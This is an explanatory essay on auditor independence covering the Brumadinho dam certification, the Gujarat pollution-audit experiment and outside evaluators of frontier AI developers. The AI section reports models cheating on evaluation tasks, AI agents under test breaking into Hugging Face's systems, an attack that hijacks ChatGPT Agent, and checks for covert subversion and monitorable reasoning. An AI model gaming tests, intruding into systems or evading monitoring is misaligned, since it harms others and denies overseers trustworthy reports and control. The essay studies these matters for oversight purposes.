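A slope's factor of safety is the strength it has divided by the strength it needs to stay up. If a slope needs 1,000 units of strength and has 1,090, the factor is 1.09. If the factor is below 1, the calculation predicts a collapse.

TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for Dam I in its undrained analysis, which assumes that the water has no time to escape. Experts had recommended at least 1.3. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), the analysis also indicated that the whole dam would fail at once if the tailings liquefied.

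A slope with a safety factor of 1.3 can lose 23% of its strength before the factor falls to 1 (1 − 1/1.3), but a slope at 1.09 can lose only 8%. Engineers need the larger margin because they never know the strength exactly. If the tailings were 10% weaker than TÜV SÜD assumed, the true factor was 0.98 (1.09 × 0.9).

An error of that size was quite possible. The calculation relied on piezometers, which measure water pressure inside the dam, and World Mine Tailings Failures calls their readings unreliable. It also says the contractors had not correctly installed any of the inclinometers, which measure movement.

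### A consultant that would not sign

Twice a year, Brazilian mining companies must send the national mining regulator a stability declaration for each dam, signed by a specialist auditor. Without one, operations at the dam must stop, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). An auditor in Brazil therefore had more direct power than the Manchester boiler inspectors, whose reports owners could ignore.

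The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* reports that in 2003 an auditor recommended that Vale analyse the risk of liquefaction at Dam I. Auditors also told Vale that the dam's factor of safety was too low and that it had drainage problems. In 2017, during a periodic safety review, the consultancy Potamos calculated a factor of about 1.06 and would not certify the dam, and TÜV SÜD took over.

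A rule like the ship classification societies' transfer agreement could have required TÜV SÜD to answer Potamos's objection before signing. Even requiring Vale to tell the regulator why it had changed consultants would have drawn attention to the low figure.

TÜV SÜD's subsidiary signed declarations in June and September 2018 that the dam was stable. According to Insurance Journal (2019), its audit report, last updated that August, certified the dam as sound but raised concerns about drainage and monitoring. The report included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended equipment that could detect tiny movements in the soil. The audit suggested 17 improvements, and Vale said it had made them all, according to Mining Technology.

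The report justified the certificate by saying that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability, a claim still in dispute. Hill (2019) writes in the BBC investigation *Brazil dam* that emails showed TÜV SÜD's analyses falling short of the official level needed for certification. TÜV SÜD maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards. Even if it is right about the law, 1.09 was not a comfortable margin for a dam with people living and working below it.

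In March 2019, two months after the collapse, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams because "optimistic choices of parameters were used on those calculations". The letter suggests that the problem went beyond one dam, though it does not prove that TÜV SÜD's engineers had been too optimistic about Dam I.

### The engineers' messages and the other contracts

Investigators seized emails and documents from TÜV SÜD. One message from 15 May 2018 read, "The results and figures leave us in a very vulnerable position." Another from 9 November, after the second declaration, read, "This dam has a liquefaction problem." BBC News also describes an exchange two days after the collapse in which employees acknowledged certifying three other dams. One told his boss not to worry, because the collapse had affected all three. The BBC took him to mean that nobody could now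 check the work.

The people suing TÜV SÜD cite internal messages from May 2018 in which staff worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of its dams, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026). The contracts evidently covered a good deal of work, since the March 2019 letter concerned nine dams. Forensic examiners quoted by Brasil de Fato say Vale had hired the firm as both a consultant and an external auditor. An auditor in that position may have to judge its own advice, and it could lose consulting fees as well as auditing fees.

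TÜV SÜD therefore risked losing its fees for Vale's other dams as well if it refused to certify Dam I. If Vale paid the firm $100,000 a year for each of ten dams (again, invented figures), refusing to certify one could cost the firm $1 million a year, ten times what it earned from that dam. The penalty must have seemed remote by comparison, since the dam had stood for more than forty years. If it had not collapsed, outsiders would probably never have read the emails.

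More testing would have added little, because the inspection had already found the hazard. TÜV SÜD had a figure well below what experts recommended, and its own engineers were worried by it. TÜV SÜD still declared the dam stable, and the client had already replaced one consultant who refused to do so.

### Ten seconds

The dam gave way at 12.28 p.m. Cameras recorded the slope collapsing in less than ten seconds. Within five minutes, 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings had poured out, about three quarters of what the dam held. The mud buried parts of the mine and houses beyond it. Brazilian accounts usually put the death toll at 272, counting the unborn children of two pregnant victims. One victim was Izabela Barroso Câmara, a 30-year-old engineer at the mine.

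Nobody could have predicted the collapse by looking at the dam. Drone footage from a week earlier showed nothing wrong. Radar, survey markers and the instruments inside the dam had detected no significant change, although satellite images later showed that the face had been sinking by up to 36 millimetres a year, which is consistent with ordinary settling. The useful warning came from a calculation, unlike in ship surveying, where a surveyor with access to the tanks can measure corroded steel.

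### What set it off

The panel concluded that two slow processes had combined to cause the collapse. The tailings were gradually deforming under the heavy load, which engineers call creep, and intense rain in late 2018 slightly weakened the drier material above the water level. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, rain alone did not bring down the dam, but rain and creep together did. They ruled out earthquakes, blasting, and the drilling that was under way on the dam when it failed.

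Brazil's Federal Police disagreed, concluding in their forensic report that the decisive cause of the collapse was the drilling and the water the crew injected into the hole. The forensic examiners quoted by Brasil de Fato cited American guidelines that recommend drilling without water in dams like this one.

According to Der Spiegel's *Dammbruch in Brasilien*, TÜV SÜD's lawyer offered another explanation in court in 2021, saying that blasting was probably to blame. This looks weak, since the nearest seismograph had recorded no blasting that day before the collapse.

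The accounts differ as follows:

| | Technical panel | Prosecutors and police | TÜV SÜD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the dam | Marginally stable, and close to failure in undrained conditions | Unsafe, as Vale and TÜV SÜD knew | Stable when its engineers signed |
| Trigger | Creep and heavy rain | Drilling with water, according to the police report | Blasting, as its lawyer suggested in 2021 |
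| Responsibility | Not covered, as the report deals only with technical causes | TÜV SÜD's staff gave in to pressure from Vale and issued a false declaration | No legal responsibility |

The disagreement between the panel and the police matters to the defendants, but it has much less bearing on whether TÜV SÜD should have signed the stability declaration. Both found that the dam was so close to failure that a modest disturbance could bring it down, and a safety factor of 1.09 should have led anyone to expect that.

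### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD argues that the dam was stable at the time of the declarations. In a reply to critics, it said the declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received the document. It also says that Brazilian officials inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the collapse. In 2022 it blamed Vale for not following requirements, according to Abendzeitung's *Prozess gegen TÜV Süd nach Staudamm-Katastrophe geht weiter*.

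The dam was stable only in the narrow sense that it was standing and its calculated factor of safety was above 1. Anyone could see that it was standing, but the regulator needed a specialist to judge whether its safety margin was adequate. The officials' visit is also a weak defence, because the dam showed no signs of distress on video and would have shown none to them.

The argument about causation is stronger. The declaration did not itself weaken the dam, so the claimants have to show what would have happened without it. They say that a refusal would have led to evacuations, restrictions on work and warnings to the public. That seems likely, because the law would then have required operations to stop, though Vale might have found a third consultant.

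After the collapse, Vale pointed to the auditors, saying the dam "had all its certificates of safety and stability". Vale relied on TÜV SÜD's signature, while TÜV SÜD cites the officials' visit. The port and oil-company inspectors who examined the Erika similarly relied on her class records.

### The criminal case in Brazil

Prosecutors have charged 16 people who worked for Vale or TÜV SÜD with homicide and environmental crimes, and have also charged both companies. In the homicide charges, prosecutors allege that the defendants knowingly accepted the risk of killing people, but not that they wanted to.

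An appeals court dropped Vale's former president from the case in March 2024 for lack of evidence that he was involved. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against him in April 2026, according to Boa Vista Agora's *STJ autoriza retomada de ação contra ex-presidente da Vale* (2026).

Hearings began on 23 February 2026, more than seven years after the collapse. The court has scheduled 76 sessions, the last on 17 May 2027. The judge will then decide whether to send the case to a jury, as Portal do Holanda's *Após 7 anos, Justiça inicia audiências sobre a tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026) explains.

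In June 2026 three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale asked the Superior Court of Justice to end the case against them. Their lawyers argued that the accusation had changed, because the indictment described liquefaction without a definite trigger and the police now blamed drilling. The court unanimously refused. According to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*, the lead judge held that long neglect and a final trigger could both have contributed, and that the trial should settle the technical dispute.

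### The claim in Munich

About 1,450 relatives and survivors, together with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich for more than €600 million. The claimants presumably chose the parent because its Brazilian subsidiary could not pay nearly that much. The parent says it had no part in the declarations and that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared them, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026).

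The case began in 2019, and an attempt to settle it failed in 2021. The court follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law. Its hearings in May 2026 dealt with an expert opinion on what that law requires. A geotechnical expert must also advise on whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026).

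On 2 December 2026 the court began questioning two Brazilian engineers and a German one. It wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from them. The claimants' lawyer says that worried Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation in May 2018, and that the decision to certify followed. The first witness, a Brazilian engineer who is also a defendant in the criminal case, said that staff regarded the German as a kind of superior, according to *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. But he also said that he and the German had not discussed technical questions, as Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports. A judgment is likely in 2027.

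Munich prosecutors have been investigating TÜV SÜD's German staff since October 2019 and have not charged anyone. German media reported that the prosecutors first collected evidence at the company's headquarters in 2024, and that a ten-year time limit may prevent a trial. The prosecutors blame the delay on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

A Brazilian court has barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country, so the firm has lost business there. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay €5.8 billion for the social and environmental damage, nearly ten times what the claimants want from TÜV SÜD. Vale's shares recovered most of their losses within a year of the collapse. In December 2019 they were about 5% below their price just before the collapse, although the Brazilian market had risen 18%, according to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames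 Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019).

### New rules for tailings dams

In 2019 Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 the minimum factor of safety for undrained conditions, so an auditor who calculated 1.09 today could not claim that the rules set no minimum. A 2020 federal law banned upstream dams, ordered owners to dismantle existing ones and raised the maximum fine to 1 billion reais. Many owners missed the original deadline for dismantling them, February 2022. The ban is probably the most effective of these measures because it does not depend on an auditor refusing a client.

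The mining industry's international council, the UN Environment Programme and a network of investors published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. It requires an independent safety review at least every five years for the dams whose failure would do the most harm. A contractor cannot review the same dam twice in a row, and must certify in writing that it follows good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest.

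A reviewer that cannot be hired for a dam's next review has less to lose by failing the dam. But the mining company still chooses and pays the reviewer, and can offer it work on other dams.

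## The Gujarat experiment: changing who pays the auditor

In 2009 four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began testing whether environmental auditors would report differently if the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. The researchers could send a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains a few days later and count how often the first team's readings were false. After the Brumadinho collapse, by contrast, outsiders learned what the auditors had thought only because investigators seized their emails.

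### An audit for less than it cost

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

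The rules looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and it could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plant owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The board thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board ignored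 them, but the court refused.

### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
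- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, who did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

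The first two changes reduced the fees an auditor could lose by failing a plant, and the repeat measurements made false readings more likely to be caught. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented the readings at ten plants would have faced an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

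### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results concern particulates, the fine soot and dust that leave a boiler's chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Particulate readings | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

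Under the old rules, nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings bunched below the limit, between about 112 and 150 milligrams. The repeat measurements did not, which rules out two innocent explanations. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply because filters cost money to run, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet, the repeat measurements would have bunched there too.

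The repeat measurements also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured such a plant would have had no reason to make it look dirtier. Most likely, many auditors took no sample and wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

At plants under the old rules, 56% of the repeat readings across all pollutants were within the limits, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

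Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. This suggests that many of the firms filing false reports could do the job properly when they had reason to.

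### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants). The difference was 0.30 for water pollutants but only 0.05 for air pollutants, and the air result could easily be chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

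The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished them most. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times a limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was at less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

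The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports that plants cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. This overstates the evidence on air pollution, for which the published paper found no clear effect.

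Duflo and colleagues also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. These estimates rest mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does, so a regulator should not rely on the exact figures, but the costs could be several times higher and still be less than the estimated benefits.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot show the effect of changing only who paid the auditor. Every plant under the new rules got the whole package of changes, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

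Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money. Repeat measurements are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins business. A randomly assigned auditor may still invent readings if the fee does not cover the cost of taking them.

There is some separate evidence for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the repeat visits. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while it stayed flat at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also appear to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after they learned of a repeat visit there.

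The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to show that independent auditors outperform those whom the audited firm picks and pays. The blogger called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline and said some Indian states already used random, independent audits for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but the old system was a working legal requirement with penalties and a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client. Many inspection schemes rely on similar safeguards, and in Gujarat these had not stopped auditors from inventing numbers.

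### Car tests in New York

Evidence from New York suggests that fixing an inspector's fee does little good if the client can still choose the inspector. The state sets the price of a car's emissions test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study), and licensed private garages do most of the testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%, after controlling for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

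The stations might have differed in other ways, and the researchers say that they cannot definitively show cause and effect. But several patterns point to competition for customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or utility, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars. Having more rivals nearby raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones.
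- Competition had a much stronger effect on stations in their first year, which still had to attract customers.

The estimate implies at least 39,000 extra passes over four years. That is only about 2% of the number of failed tests, so competition from garages within a couple of blocks explains a small part of the improper passes. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail passed fraudulently. Even a garage with no close rival has a reason to please its customers, because they can drive to one further away.

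Central payment works best when the inspector has nothing else to sell to the client. For a garage that tested cars, the test fee was a small part of what it could lose by failing one. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep could cost more than $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Paying for the tests from a central fund would have removed little of the pressure to pass cars, because the garage would still have wanted the repair work. TÜV SÜD was in a similar position because it had other contracts with Vale.

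### Factory audits and what auditors miss

Western brands often hire private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits, which one large firm conducted at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

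This finding fits the results from Gujarat, but here nobody assigned the payer at random. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, or may be preparing to show the results to several customers.

Auditors also reported fewer violations when the team had less training, when it included someone who had audited the factory before, and when all its members were men. Training matters because some violations are hard to see, and changing who pays the auditor does not fix that. Auditors' managers told the researchers that experience teaches people how to detect child labour even when no children are in the factory that day.

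The finding about returning auditors is harder to interpret, because a factory may have fixed the problems those auditors found last time. But it also fits the researchers' view that people tend to recheck problems they already know about and grow closer to the managers they meet.

### Did the reform last?

Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the guidelines also require double-checks of the auditors' work. It describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested and does not mention the accuracy bonus.

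The rules remained in place after the experiment ended, but the reports may not have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. Comparing audits with new repeat measurements by a team that had not worked with those auditors would show whether the reports were still accurate.

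3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, reports that the findings informed discussions among other Indian regulators. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and jurisdiction that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

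### Rare disasters

Smoke readings are easy to check because someone can measure the pollution again ten days later. Nobody can measure a dam's chance of collapse that way. Suppose an auditor puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 500 (these figures are invented). The dam would still have a 98% chance of standing ten years later, so its survival would be almost no evidence of whether the auditor was right. A regulator overseeing 500 such dams could expect about one collapse a year and would soon learn that the estimates were wrong, but only after collapses that killed people.

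A second inspector can still check many of the facts that a safety judgement depends on, such as the thickness of a tanker's plates or the water pressure in a dam. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. According to Short and colleagues, auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. A second inspector arriving unannounced could well have found the locked doors, even without being able to predict the fire.

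Repeat checks are less useful where the judgement depends on assumptions. A bonus for matching a second engineer's estimate rewards agreement, and both engineers may share an optimistic assumption about the strength of the tailings. At Brumadinho the two consultancies calculated almost the same factor of safety, so this kind of bonus would have penalised neither. But only one was willing to sign, and random assignment would have prevented Vale from replacing the one that refused.

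Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors who can do one another's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all using standard methods, but far fewer people can assess a large tailings dam or an airliner's flight controls. Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to such clients for more than a year, though this gives them longer to become friendly with the client. A single term of several years, which the client can neither cut short nor renew, would be a reasonable compromise.

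## Outside evaluators of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly choose their own evaluators, the outside organisations that test their models or examine their safety practices. Plants in Gujarat also chose their own inspectors before the reform. METR, the best-known evaluator, accepts no payment for assessing risks, so a developer cannot put pressure on it by threatening to withhold fees. But METR needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model or the company's internal records.

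### What evaluators do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would covertly work against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and how good developers' own tests are. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not need developers' money, but its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

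Capability tests measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards, and the raw text the model generates while working out an answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, meaning passing a task by a forbidden shortcut.

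In a hypothetical example, a model passes 60 of 100 four-hour tasks, 20 of them by cheating. The model's time horizon is longer than four hours if METR counts those 20 as passes, and shorter than four hours if it counts them as failures.

Other tests try to defeat a product's safeguards. The UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its users. The center's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time.

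Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do. Under a contract announced in November 2026, Apollo is checking four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that hostile testing does not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are acceptably safe. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was an internal survey that was poor evidence about risk because of its small sample and its wording. A reviewer can find a bad argument without testing the model, but may have to accept the developer's data.

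### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, because its developer may be running it internally or a thief may copy it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine the company too, including its information security, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. The auditors would check the company's claims and whether it follows its own policies.

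Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month window for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In this pilot, METR examined the risks from AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) working inside those companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

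| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor must take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
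| AAL-3 | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks, in greater depth | Fewer assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception | No important claim that the company could have falsified | Not yet feasible |

The difference matters most when a company leaves something out. The FAA depended on Boeing to report changes to MCAS, so it was in roughly the position of an auditor at the lower levels. At higher levels, an auditor might interview staff and see training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions. To protect secrets, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

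Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing. This makes their admission that nobody can yet do the two highest levels more convincing.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before a developer has prepared for them. Anthropic had started discussing the project with METR earlier that year.

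METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the project, or about 28 weeks of one person's work in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and saw internal figures on computing power, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse data.

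Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

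METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had estimated much larger effects in informal polls, with some saying that the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

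Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public has METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. Redactions don't always matter this much. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Sato listed what METR had removed, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

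The visit still revealed something outsiders could not have learned from public documents. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had described AI's speed-up of its research as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR read both versions and told the public that the published one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

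### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders examine its internal records, and they published their findings in August.

The team consisted of two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days. METR's policy of accepting no compensation for risk assessment covers incident investigations like this one, so the team depended on OpenAI for its invitation rather than for pay.

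The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Using AI to investigate AI may have been the only practical choice, but an investigator who relies on a faulty summary will not know which transcripts to read next.

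Mother Jones concludes that the investigation was incomplete. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves reported most of the limits it describes. Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who was the team's main technical contact, credits the investigation with revealing the scale of the incident.

An investigator of an accident has the advantage of a definite event to explain, and computer logs may preserve more detail about it than a wreck on the seabed does. In a July post, METR had set out which questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and what access it might need. METR's approach includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, and six days is little time for all of that.

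### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company. They would have access comparable to its own risk staff's and could publish what they found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly. The two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Brumadinho illustrates the risk, because TÜV SÜD had other contracts with Vale to protect. A consultancy that works with a developer to sell its products would have even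 more to lose by criticising the developer.

METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received laptops, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These terms are separate from those of the eleven-week assessment. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and limited redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

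UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The terms had improved quickly. For the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. As late as 20 October, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but a veto can influence a draft even if no one uses it.

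Evaluators who work inside a company's offices risk losing their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lloyd's Register moved its surveyors between ports because of the same concern. But Chiodo also said that auditors need people more than documents, because a million files are no use to someone who does not know where to look. Krywko reports both remarks in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Rotating evaluators every year or two might keep most of the benefit of working on site, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

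### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and both linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He wrote that talking to METR "was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both accounts.

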